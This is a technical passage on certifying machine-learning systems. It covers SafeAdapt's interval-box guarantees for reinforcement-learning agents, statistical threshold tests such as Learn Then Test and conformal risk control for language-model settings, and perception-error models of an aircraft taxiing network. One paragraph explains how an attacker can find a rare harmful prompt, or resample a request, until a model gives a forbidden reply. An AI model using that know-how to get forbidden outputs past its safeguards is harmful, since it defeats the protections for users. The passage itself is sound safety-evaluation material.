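Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used this trade-off in a separate experiment on the hardest version of Split-MNIST, with two pairs and 15 runs. They used a small amount of data from the second pair in advance to estimate which weights that pair would need, then froze the others so that the box could be wider for the weights that remained. They estimated importance in two ways. *Fisher information* measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight, and *synaptic intelligence* measures how much each weight contributed to reducing the loss during training.

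| Share of weights frozen | Accuracy on second pair, synaptic intelligence | Accuracy on second pair, Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 82.5% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 85% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

An accuracy of 0.20 is worse than guessing between the two new digits. The network has to choose among old and new digits, and the researchers had noticed that after the first task it confidently gave one of the old ones for almost any image. Inside an ordinary box, the weights often cannot move far enough to change this. (The researchers also added a penalty for confident predictions on random noise, to make the starting network less biased.)

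The rise from 0.20 to 0.73 is large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 at the best setting. Exactly which setting is best is less certain, since the difference in results between the 80% and 82.5% settings could easily be chance. The researchers also chose 82.5% based on accuracy on the second pair, so a new experiment with that setting might do slightly worse.

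However, engineers rarely have data from the next task in advance. Without such data, the researchers froze weights that mattered for the old pair, and the best result was 0.39. For the linear layers on OpenAI's embeddings, using data from the next task gave results at least as good as not using it in every setting tested.

### From average accuracy to single actions

All these certificates allow some errors, as long as average performance is good enough. SafeAdapt, a method from April 2026, applies the same kind of box to reinforcement learning. A single wrong action there can cause an accident, so SafeAdapt's specification covers each dangerous state separately.

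The engineer begins by labelling actions as safe or unsafe. In the game Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid to a goal and must avoid holes in the ice, so any move into a hole is unsafe. A program can label the actions by applying a rule to every position, such as "if a hole is next to the agent, moving towards it is unsafe". It keeps only the states with at least one unsafe action, called dangerous states, and lists the safe actions for each. Every dangerous state must have at least one safe action.

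The agent's network scores each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When deployed, the agent takes the most probable action, which is known as greedy choice. The specification requires this action to be safe in every dangerous state.

Like accuracy, this condition needs a smooth substitute during the search, and SafeAdapt uses the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has k safe actions, their total must exceed

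k/(1 + k).

The average probability of a safe action is then more than 1/(1 + k), so at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(1 + k). All unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(1 + k), so none of them can be the most probable action.

With two safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 2/3. Below it, the total probability of the safe actions doesn't reliably show whether the most probable action is safe. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40, the total is 0.60 and the top action is safe. If the safe actions have 0.38 and 0.23 and the unsafe one has 0.39, the total rises to 0.61 but the top action is unsafe. Simply raising the total could therefore make an agent less safe until the total passes the threshold.

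The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An agent that gives its one safe action a probability of 0.25 and each of four unsafe actions 0.1875 still chooses safely, even though 0.25 is below the k = 1 threshold of 0.5. For simplicity, SafeAdapt applies the strictest threshold to all dangerous states. If some state has three safe actions, the total probability of the safe actions must exceed 3/4 in every dangerous state. With many safe actions, the threshold approaches 1.

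The agent first learns the original task, then receives extra training until its top action is safe in every dangerous state. If the extra training fails to achieve this, the procedure stops. Otherwise, the program looks for the largest box centred on the agent's weights in which interval propagation proves the condition for every dangerous state. Finally, the agent learns the new task by ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the program clips the weights back into the box after each update.

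This certificate needs no sampling correction because the list contains every dangerous state of the original task. The proof also holds from any starting position because the agent never chooses an unsafe action, wherever it is.

### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

In the Frozen Lake experiment, the holes move in the new task. The experiment compared SafeAdapt with unconstrained retraining and with elastic weight consolidation, using ten random seeds for each method. The first three columns below refer to the original lake, and the last to the new one.

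| Method | Dangerous states with a safe choice | Runs without an unsafe move | Reward | Reward on new lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unconstrained retraining | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

After unconstrained retraining, the agent still chose safely in 88% of dangerous states, but nine runs out of ten ended in a hole because one bad choice on the agent's usual route is enough to cause a fall. SafeAdapt's reward of 0.90 means that one agent in ten no longer reached the goal on the original lake, though that agent still met the specification because it did not fall into a hole.

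Ten runs per method is a small sample. If elastic weight consolidation and SafeAdapt were equally safe, all four unsafe runs would come from the same method by chance about 9% of the time. SafeAdapt's score is supported by a proof, so it does not depend on this comparison. The score of 0.60 for elastic weight consolidation is much less certain, and it applies to only one penalty strength. A stronger penalty would hold the weights closer to their old values and might preserve more safety, while reducing performance on the new task somewhat.

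In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples on a 5 × 5 grid and must avoid poisoned ones, which move to other places in the new task. Both unprotected methods chose safely in 93% of dangerous states on average, and their test runs never reached the states where they chose badly, so the agent never collected a poisoned apple. SafeAdapt therefore had no safety advantage in these runs, though its certificate would matter if the agent started somewhere else. SafeAdapt's reward on the original task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same drop as after unconstrained retraining. On the new task, SafeAdapt and unconstrained retraining both earned 0.96.

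A further test used larger versions of Frozen Lake with holes in a diagonal arrangement. The network's hidden layers stayed the same size.

| Size of lake | Safe runs, unconstrained | Safe runs, elastic weight consolidation | Safe runs, SafeAdapt | SafeAdapt's success on new lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

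The other two methods always succeeded on the new lake, so the drop to 0.88 may be an early sign that the box leaves too little room as the list of dangerous states grows. It may also reflect a single unlucky run. The stated number of seeds is ten, but seven successes in eight runs would give the reported mean of 0.88 and standard deviation of 0.33.

### Listed states and the original task

The proof depends on a complete list of states, which is easy to produce for a grid with 64 positions. A 100 × 100 pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has 256^10,000 possible values, a number with 24,083 digits, which is too many for any rule to label the safe actions one by one. An engineer could certify a sample of images instead, but the guarantee would need the same sampling correction as the accuracy certificates.

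The networks are also small. The one for the 4 × 4 lake has two hidden layers of 64 units and fewer than 6,000 constants, similar in size to the quadrotor controller. These experiments do not test how quickly the boxes shrink in deeper networks.

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli present CertAlign, a method that confines updates to weights that provably retain the agent's behaviour on the original task. They tested it on the grid-based Frozen Lake and on Lunar Lander, in which a simulated craft has to land. The craft's position and speed vary continuously, so its states cannot all be listed, and a proof has to cover either whole ranges of states or only selected ones. They report that CertAlign was the only method tested that preserved the original behaviour both provably and in practice.

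The labels in SafeAdapt also depend on the engineer knowing what each action does. If the agent sometimes slid sideways on the ice, a move labelled safe could end in a hole. The proof would still be correct about which actions the agent chooses, but it would no longer guarantee that the agent avoids the holes.

Even with perfect labels, the certificate covers only the original task. In Frozen Lake, the network's input includes a task marker, and every state on the certified list has the original lake's marker, so an agent on the new lake never encounters those states. Its safety there comes entirely from the new training. To get a guarantee for the new lake, an engineer has to label its dangerous states too, check the retrained agent on them, and compute another box.

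The task marker also makes it easier for the box to contain an agent that performs well on both lakes, because the network can learn to act differently at the same position on each. Poisoned Apple has no marker, so the agent has to tell the tasks apart by where the apples are.

### Why random choice voids the certificate

SafeAdapt proves that the most probable action is safe, so the proof does not cover agents that sample their actions according to the probabilities. Softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so such an agent can take an unsafe action in any dangerous state.

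The risk can be large. If a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one, the certificate ensures that the safe ones have a total probability above 3/4, so the unsafe one may have a probability of almost 1/4. On a route through six such states, an agent that samples its actions could have only about an 18% chance (0.75⁶) of avoiding the unsafe action. A greedy agent with the same network and certificate would never take it.

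Even the figure of 3/4 may not apply to the probabilities the agent actually draws from, because SafeAdapt can rescale the scores before checking the condition. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change which action a greedy agent takes, but it can change the risk for an agent that draws at random. For example, if each of the three safe actions has a score 0.1 higher than the unsafe one, their total probability is about 0.77 with the original scores and about 0.89 after multiplying by ten.

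This distinction already matters during training, because PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used here, explores by drawing actions at random. The Frozen Lake experiments also added a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. The theorem guarantees that the agent remains safe on the original task after every update, but only if it acts greedily. An agent that explored while practising on that task could still fall into a hole.

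An engineer who needs the agent to choose actions randomly can require a bound on the probability of unsafe actions. For example, if the unsafe actions in any dangerous state have a total probability of at most 0.001, an agent that passes through 20 such states takes an unsafe action with a probability of at most 2%. Interval propagation can check this condition using the agent's real probabilities. But the safe actions must then have a total probability of at least 0.999 in every dangerous state, instead of 0.75, so the box would be smaller, and an agent that passes the greedy test might have no box.

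## Statistical tests of thresholds and text-generation settings

A language model usually draws each word at random too, and nobody can list its dangerous states. An engineer can still choose its settings by testing them on examples. For example, an assistant might use a language model to answer customers' questions. It gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, and passes the question to a person if the score is below a threshold. The specification allows it to answer at most 5% of all questions wrongly.

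Picking a threshold that produces at most 50 wrong answers on 1,000 test questions does not guarantee that its true rate of wrong answers is at most 5%. A threshold with a true rate of 5.5% passes this test about 27% of the time, and trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance.

### Learn Then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns the choice of setting into a series of hypothesis tests. The engineer first lists the candidate settings, here ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Each test question has a loss of 1 if the assistant answers it wrongly and 0 otherwise. The *risk* of a threshold is its average loss over the whole population of questions. The engineer also fixes a limit α = 0.05 on the risk and a permitted chance of error δ = 0.1 (90% confidence).

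For each threshold, the hypothesis to test is that its risk exceeds 5%. A threshold therefore counts as unsafe until the data refute this. The evidence takes the form of a *p-value*, which is small when such a good result would be unlikely at an unsafe threshold. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, derive one from Hoeffding's inequality:

p = exp(−2n·(α − r)²),

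where n is the number of test questions and r the observed share of wrong answers. If r is above α, p is 1. Two wrong answers in 1,000 give p = exp(−2,000 × 0.048²), or just under 0.01.

For a single threshold, a p-value of at most 0.1 would be enough. But if ten barely unsafe thresholds each independently had a 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass 65% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of thresholds tested, so each p-value must be at most 0.01. The correction is valid for any dependence between the tests, which matters because all ten use the same questions.

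Testing in a fixed order avoids the division. The engineer chooses the order before seeing the data, tests each threshold at the full 0.1, and stops at the first one that does not pass. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most 0.1. The natural order here starts with the strictest threshold. Starting at 0.50 would be equally valid, but the procedure might stop immediately and keep no thresholds.

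With some invented results, the two corrections work out as follows:

| Threshold | Wrong answers in 1,000 | p-value | Bonferroni | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.008 | keep | keep |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.00997 | keep | keep |
| 0.85 | 5 | 0.017 | reject | keep |
| 0.80 | 9 | 0.035 | reject | keep |
| 0.75 | 14 | 0.075 | reject | keep |
| 0.70 | 19 | 0.146 | reject | stop |

With a probability of at least 90%, every threshold on the final list has a risk of at most 5%. Since this guarantee covers the whole list at once, the engineer may choose any threshold from it, even by using the same 1,000 questions. The obvious choice is 0.75, which lets the assistant answer the most questions. If the list is empty, the engineer needs more data, a better model or a higher risk limit.

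Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative here because it has to hold for any losses between 0 and 1, including ones that vary far more than rare errors do. When every loss is 0 or 1, the engineer can instead calculate the exact binomial probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate is 5%. The table shows the maximum number of wrong answers that each test allows.

| Test cases and correction | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
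|---|---|---|
| 1,000, ten thresholds with Bonferroni | 2 (0.2%) | 34 (3.4%) |
| 1,000, fixed order | 16 (1.6%) | 40 (4.0%) |
| 10,000, fixed order | 392 (3.9%) | 471 (4.7%) |

An assistant that never answers meets the specification, so an engineer can add a limit on how often the assistant passes questions on. A setting must then pass both tests, so its p-value is the larger of their two p-values. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this method to control two error rates of an image classifier, choosing from about a million pairs of thresholds. The Bonferroni correction would have required p-values below one in ten million. They instead used a generalisation of fixed-order testing, in which each pair that passes transfers its share of δ to its neighbours. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chosen pair broke a limit 10% of the time, exactly the rate they had permitted. The stated confidence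 may therefore include no safety margin.

Farzaneh and Simeone compared Learn Then Test with ordinary tuning, which picks the setting with the fewest errors. They tried twelve settings of a simple classifier for images of clothing, with a limit of 20% on the error rate. The chosen setting exceeded the limit in 53% of runs with ordinary tuning and 3% with Learn Then Test. Among the settings that passed Learn Then Test, they also chose the one with the fewest errors. That setting always has the smallest p-value, so both methods, as described, pick the same setting whenever any setting passes. The difference can therefore come only from runs in which Learn Then Test returned no setting. Declining to choose is useful, but the experiment does not show that Learn Then Test found a safe setting that tuning missed.

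### Values between the tested ones

The test at 0.75 also covers higher, untested thresholds. Raising the threshold can make the system refer a question to a person instead of answering it wrongly, but it cannot add wrong answers, so the risk never rises. If 0.75 is safe, every value from 0.75 to 1 is too. The same kind of argument let one check cover many time limits in an L/U automaton.

This advantage disappears if the specification instead limits the share of *given* answers that are wrong. At a threshold of 0.7, the assistant might answer 500 questions and get 20 wrong, which is 4%. At 0.9, it might answer 100 and get 6 wrong, which is 6%, because its wrong answers on one topic have high confidence scores. The stricter threshold has the higher risk, so a pass at 0.7 does not imply a pass at 0.9.

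Raising the temperature does not have a consistent effect either. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) measured the mismatch between models' random outputs and a target distribution at several temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increased the mismatch from 0.244 to 0.416 for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, but reduced it from 0.307 to 0.229 for Qwen3-14B. Testing a model at temperatures of 0.7 and 0.9 therefore does not certify it at 0.8.

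Testing a finer grid narrows the gaps but makes the correction stricter. With 1,000 questions and no wrong answers, Hoeffding's p-value is 0.0067, so no threshold can pass a Bonferroni correction for 15 or more candidates. The exact binomial test is much less restrictive and would still allow 25 wrong answers with 1,000 candidates. An alternative is a bound that holds for all values at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed one and found its practical performance "quite poor", because it solves a harder problem than the engineer needs to.

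### Conformal risk control

When the loss never rises as a setting becomes stricter, a simpler rule is available. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the loosest threshold that satisfies

(n·r + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss. This amounts to adding one imaginary test case with the worst possible outcome. For the assistant, B is 1, and the rule allows 49 wrong answers in 1,000, compared with 40 for the exact test in fixed order.

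Conformal risk control allows more because its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the expected loss on the next question to at most 5%, averaged over both the question and the test sets that the engineer might have drawn. One test set may therefore lead to a threshold with a risk of 6% and another to a threshold with a risk of 4%. Unlike conformal risk control, Learn Then Test limits how often the chosen threshold's risk exceeds 5%.

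An experiment on finding polyps in medical images illustrates the difference. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed, and the limit was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 images for calibration, the average loss was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly symmetric, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, though some of the variation between splits comes from the 781 images used for checking. A company that calibrates hundreds of systems might accept this, because losses above and below the limit average out. For a single system, a guarantee about the specific threshold chosen is more useful.

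If the loss can rise and fall, the rule can fail badly. For example, if 10,000 settings each fail on half of all cases, independently of one another, at least one will almost certainly pass all ten cases in a ten-case test by luck. Under a limit of 10%, the rule accepts that setting because 1/11 is below 0.1, although its true risk is 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any stricter one, but this is wasteful unless the original loss was nearly monotone.

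### The scenario approach

The *scenario approach* samples situations, finds a solution that works in all of them, and bounds the chance that it fails in a new one. In the watchdog model, an engineer timed a network on 100,000 images and found that the slowest took 80 ms, but the model had no bound on how often future images would take longer. The scenario approach can supply one. If more than a share ε of future images took longer than 80 ms, the chance that none of N independent test images did would be less than (1 − ε)^N. For N = 100,000, this is 1% when ε is about one in 21,700. So, with 99% confidence, at most about one image in 21,700 takes longer than 80 ms. At ten images per second, that allows an overrun every 36 minutes on average.

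Only the slowest measurement determined the limit. When more samples are needed to determine the solution, the bound becomes weaker. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) applies this idea, known as *compression*, to a solution with many constants, a neural network V that assigns a number to each state of a physical system. V must be at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. At each of the T steps of a run, any rise in V must be less than 1/T of the gap between its highest starting value and its lowest unsafe value. If the lowest unsafe value is 1, the highest starting value is 0 and a run has 50 steps, V may rise by less than 0.02 per step, so it cannot reach the unsafe level during the run. Rickard and colleagues train V on sampled runs and bound the probability that a new run violates these conditions.

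The samples must be independent, and camera images often are not. A hundred thousand frames from ten drives contain far less information than a hundred thousand frames that each come from a different drive. Samari and Lavaei (2025) note in *Data-Driven Dynamic Controller Synthesis for Discrete-Time General Nonlinear Systems* that scenario methods may need up to millions of runs in practice. Their method needs only one run, but the engineer must supply a list of functions that includes every term in the system's equations of motion.

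### Tests that are costly or dangerous

Running every setting on every test case can take a lot of time and computation, so engineers would like to drop poor settings early. Ordinary p-values are not valid for this, because each extra check gives an unsafe setting another chance to pass by luck. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an adaptive version of Learn Then Test that solves this problem with a score that it updates as results come in.

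For the assistant, the score can start at 1 and be multiplied by 1.025 after each question without a wrong answer and by 0.525 after each wrong one. At a true risk of exactly 5%, these factors average 1, and at a higher risk the score tends to shrink. The chance that an unsafe threshold ever reaches a score of 10 is therefore at most one in ten, however often the engineer checks it. A threshold can pass after 94 questions without an error, and each wrong answer means about 26 more error-free questions are needed. To test ten thresholds with a Bonferroni correction, the engineer requires a score of 100.

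Even one trial of a bad setting can do damage, such as when a poor gain crashes a real quadrotor. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a model that predicts how well untried settings will perform and uses it to choose the next trial. Farzaneh and Simeone point out that the ordinary form gives no guarantee about the setting it returns. *Safe Bayesian optimisation* starts from a setting known to be safe and tries only settings for which even the model's pessimistic prediction meets the safety limit.

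For example, a quadrotor that must stay below 1.4 m might peak at 1.2 m with a gain of 2.0. If the peak changes by at most 1 m per unit of gain, every gain from 1.8 to 2.2 is safe to try. A trial at 2.2 that peaks at 1.25 m then extends the safe range to 2.35. The program usually makes its predictions with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose error bars widen with distance from the tested settings.

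Unlike Learn Then Test, this method covers values between the trials, but only if the smoothness assumption is correct. If the peak can actually change by 3 m per unit, the trial at 2.2 could reach 1.8 m. The trials may not reveal the mistake until the quadrotor has broken the limit.

### Temperatures, prompts and abstention

Testing a temperature setting requires only a rule for judging replies. The engineer samples user prompts at random, generates one reply to each at the chosen temperature, and counts the replies that contain forbidden text. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than one reply in a thousand contains such text, the exact test requires 2,302 replies with no failures. Testing ten temperatures with a Bonferroni correction requires 4,603 replies for each. With Hoeffding's inequality, even one temperature would require about 1.15 million replies.

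Typical experiments with generation settings are much smaller. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) tested four prompts at six temperatures between 0.7 and 1.3, with about 100 problems for each combination. Accuracy varied by 0.18 across the combinations for one model and by 0.15 for another, and no prompt was best for every model. Differences of a few hundredths were within sampling noise. At this sample size, a test using Hoeffding's inequality and a Bonferroni correction for 24 combinations would pass a combination only if its observed error rate were at least about 17 percentage points below the limit. Temperature and other generation settings can also affect how often a model refuses requests.

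Prompts are easier to test because an engineer usually has a finite list of them. Farzaneh and Simeone tested 100 prompts that asked a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with an error limit of 20%. They wanted the shortest acceptable prompt, since shorter prompts cost less. All three testing methods met the statistical requirement, and the one that used another model's guesses about which prompts were more reliable found the shortest prompt.

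However, this requirement limited the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of unsafe prompts on the final list, to 10%, but did not limit the chance that the list contains any unsafe prompt. A list of 20 prompts with two unsafe ones would satisfy it. If short prompts are less reliable, those two may well be the shortest, and the engineer would pick one of them. Choosing freely from the list is justified only if the test controls the chance of any error, as Bonferroni and fixed-order testing do.

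*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests abstention thresholds on multiple-choice science questions. The goal was an error rate of at most 10% on the questions the model answered, with 95% confidence. The paper compares one threshold for all questions with a method that sets separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard ones.

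| Model | Error rate if it always answers | One threshold: answered | One threshold: error rate | Group thresholds: answered | Group thresholds: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

With one threshold, Qwen's error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of trials, although the method should have limited this to 5% of trials. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, but the binomial bound they use is valid for any sample size and only becomes more cautious when the sample is small. A likelier cause is that they test 100 thresholds, each at the full 5% level, and keep the loosest one that passes, without a correction or a fixed order. They also measure violations on only about 500 answered questions,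 so a threshold with a true error rate slightly below 10% can appear to exceed 10%.

The group thresholds address a different weakness, which is that the error rate under a single threshold depends on the mix of questions. An assistant that is wrong on 2% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones has an error rate of 3.8% if a tenth of the questions are hard, and 11% if half are. When Salem and colleagues changed the mix, the error rate under the single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. With group thresholds and the original mix, Qwen and Llama never exceeded it in 500 trials, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%, but the thresholds left both models answering less than half of the questions. The guarantee may also no longer hold after a change of prompt, though Salem and colleagues report that recalibration can restore it.

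All these tests require judging the replies, and paying people to do this is expensive. A second language model can judge many more replies, but it makes mistakes. The engineer can correct for them with a small sample that people have also judged. If the automated judge flags 3% of 100,000 replies, and in a sample of 1,000 it flags 2.5% while people flag 4%, the corrected estimate is 3% + (4% − 2.5%) = 4.5%.

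In a simulated experiment on wireless scheduling, Farzaneh and Simeone used this correction to identify 94% of the safe settings from 80 labelled cases, compared with 59% from the labels alone. However, the simulated judge was unrealistically helpful, because nine tenths of each corrected observation consisted, by construction, of the true risk, which no real judge could supply. The correction remains valid with a poor judge, but it may require more labelled cases than using no judge.

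### How the guarantee differs from a proof

The proof for the braking car covers every speed and delay in the safe region, provided that the formal model is right. A statistical test needs no such model and runs on the actual system, but its guarantee covers only average behavior on inputs like those tested, and may be wrong if the test sample was favorable by chance. The guarantee also no longer holds if the mix of inputs in use differs from the mix in the test, which is known as distribution shift.

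An average is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Certifying a failure rate below one in a million with 90% confidence requires about 2.3 million independent test cases without a failure. If the model handles ten million requests a day, a rate just below that limit would still mean about ten failures a day. Farzaneh and Simeone extend the tests from averages to *quantiles*, such as the delay that only 1% of cases exceed. Quantile tests help with the slowest ordinary cases, but they cannot provide evidence about events too rare to appear in the test data.

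The average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk from an adversary. Suppose one prompt in ten million always produces a forbidden reply. The risk on ordinary traffic is then one in ten million, but an attacker who finds that prompt succeeds every time. When generation is random, an attacker can also repeat a request until it succeeds. If a prompt produces a forbidden reply once in a thousand draws at a given temperature, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

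Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) combine both kinds of guarantee in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*. They first compute a sequence of sets of states for a simulated car. They prove that from any state in one set, some permitted control moves the car into the next despite disturbances, and that the last set lies inside the target. They then train a neural network to steer the car through these sets. The proof guarantees that a safe control exists at every step, but not that the network chooses it, so the guarantee for the network's own behaviour is only statistical.

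## Case studies that replace the perception network with a model of its errors

A camera can produce far too many different images for a proof to cover, but a controller usually needs only a few numbers from each image, such as a distance or an angle. An analyst can therefore replace the camera and the network in the formal model with a table of measured error rates. For each true state of the system, the table gives the probability of every estimate the network might produce. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) builds such a model for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways.

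### The taxiing aircraft

The system's network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. It uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. The controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The researchers' industrial partner provided two safety properties. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line, or it leaves the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35° of the line, because it would be hard to manoeuvre from a larger angle.

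TaxiNet's estimates were off by 1.2 m and 7.9° on average. To get a finite model, the researchers sorted positions into five classes and headings into three. They then ran the network on 11,108 images for which they knew the true position and heading, and counted the results in a *confusion matrix*. This is the one for headings:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
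|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by the total of its row turns the matrix into transition probabilities. The aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 images and TaxiNet classified 4,748 of them correctly, so for a straight heading the model assigns a probability of 0.675 to the correct estimate, 0.304 to "left" and 0.021 to "right". A second matrix does the same for position. The result is a Markov chain that repeats four steps: estimate the position, estimate the heading, choose a command, move the aircraft. Its size depends on the number of classes, not the number of weights, so a model checker needed less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps.

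Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the failure probabilities without listing them, but the published chain is small enough to recalculate them from. Starting on the centre line and heading straight, the aircraft has a probability of about 0.9% of leaving the taxiway within three control steps, and about 1.7% of turning too far. Within nine steps, the probabilities are about 7% and 8.5%. In nearly all the early cases of turning too far, TaxiNet mistakes a straight heading for a leftward one, the controller turns right to correct it, TaxiNet fails to recognise the rightward heading (it recognises this heading only 52% of the time), and the controller turns right again.

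The researchers also tried a run-time check. From a separate set of 5,554 images, they had extracted rules linking the values of certain neurons to large errors. If an image triggers one of these rules, the system discards it and takes another, and after ten discarded images in a row it stops. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. Accuracy on these was 76% for headings and 66% for positions, compared with 70% and 62% on all images. With the new matrices, the failure probabilities over three steps fall to about 0.4% and 0.8%.

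If the ten images were independent, ten failures in a row would have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, and the check would almost never stop the aircraft. But glare that spoils one image will usually spoil the next, so a real aircraft would probably stop much more often.

### Sampling error and the choice of images

The chain uses 0.675 as an exact value, although it is an estimate from a sample. To account for this uncertainty, the researchers left the estimated probabilities as parameters and used the tool FACT. It computes a formula for the failure probability, as for any parametric Markov chain, and combines it with the counts from the confusion matrices to give a confidence interval. With a two-hour time limit, FACT could not analyze more than three control steps.

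Even this calculation required the researchers to remove every transition they had never observed, such as the one in which TaxiNet mistakes a left heading for a right one. That error did not occur in 2,101 images, but at 95% confidence its true rate could still be as high as 0.14%, and it can make the controller turn an aircraft that is already heading left further to the left. The interval hardly changed in a shorter calculation that kept these transitions, so removing them probably did little harm here. Removing them would matter more if the specification allowed only one failure in a million.

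The researchers state that the confidence intervals also assume that the test images are independent draws from the images the aircraft will encounter, and that the distribution of those images does not change. Images taken on dry afternoons satisfy neither assumption for an aircraft that taxis at night. The chain also draws a new error at every step, so it ignores any dependence between successive images, as does the simplest model of the braking car's camera.

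### Deriving what the network must satisfy

An engineer can also treat the network's estimates as unknown and compute which of them keep the aircraft safe, which requires no error rates. This is like solving the braking condition for the delay t, except that the unknown is a pattern of behaviour instead of a number. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to the same taxiing system.

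They first checked that the controller is safe if every estimate is correct, then let the network produce any estimate at any time. A program works backward from the failure states through the moves that the network cannot influence, and forbids every estimate that leads to a state it has reached. The estimates that are still allowed make up the *weakest assumption*. The aircraft is safe with a given network if and only if the network's estimates satisfy this assumption.

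With three classes of position and three of heading, the network has nine possible estimates. Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and heading right. It has to turn left immediately, and the controller turns left for three of the nine estimates:

- centre, heading right
- right of centre, heading straight
- right of centre, heading right

Any of these is acceptable, although only the last is correct. If the aircraft is to the right but heading straight, only a right turn is dangerous, and six of the nine estimates are acceptable. The requirement is therefore looser than requiring the correct estimate, and engineers can test a network against it on individual images. If the network meets all such requirements on every image, the whole system is safe.

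A deployed system does not know its true position, so the researchers also computed an assumption about the estimates alone. A monitor can enforce this assumption by stopping the aircraft whenever an estimate would violate it. The monitor has far fewer states than the controller and aircraft together. It has 7 compared with 99 for the model with nine estimates, and 301 compared with 92,709 for the model with 101 classes of position. The program computed the larger monitor in 82 seconds.

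The monitor can work without the true position because the aircraft in the model starts at a known point and moves exactly as commanded, so the commands determine its position. If the model included the drift of a real aircraft, the monitor would have to forbid more sequences of estimates. For some systems, it would have to forbid all of them.

Within the model, the monitor's guarantee holds for any camera image, including one obscured by fog or manipulated by an attacker, but maintaining it requires frequent stops. Using TaxiNet's measured error rates, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

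### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption ignores how the actual network behaves, so it may demand something that the network often fails to do. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, used both data and the safety requirement. For each true state, they defined a set of estimates, an object that later papers call a *perception contract*. A contract has to meet two conditions:

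- *Conformance*: the network's estimate always lies in the set for the true state.
- *Correctness*: the system stays safe if it receives any estimates from these sets.

Hsieh and colleagues studied a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn. Regression on simulated images determined the centre of each set, and the program then looked for the largest set around that centre that kept the vehicle safe. A program checker could then prove the system correct, provided the network matched the contract, but they only measured how often it did. In some conditions, more than 90% of the network's behaviour matched, while in other parts of the state space the match was poor.

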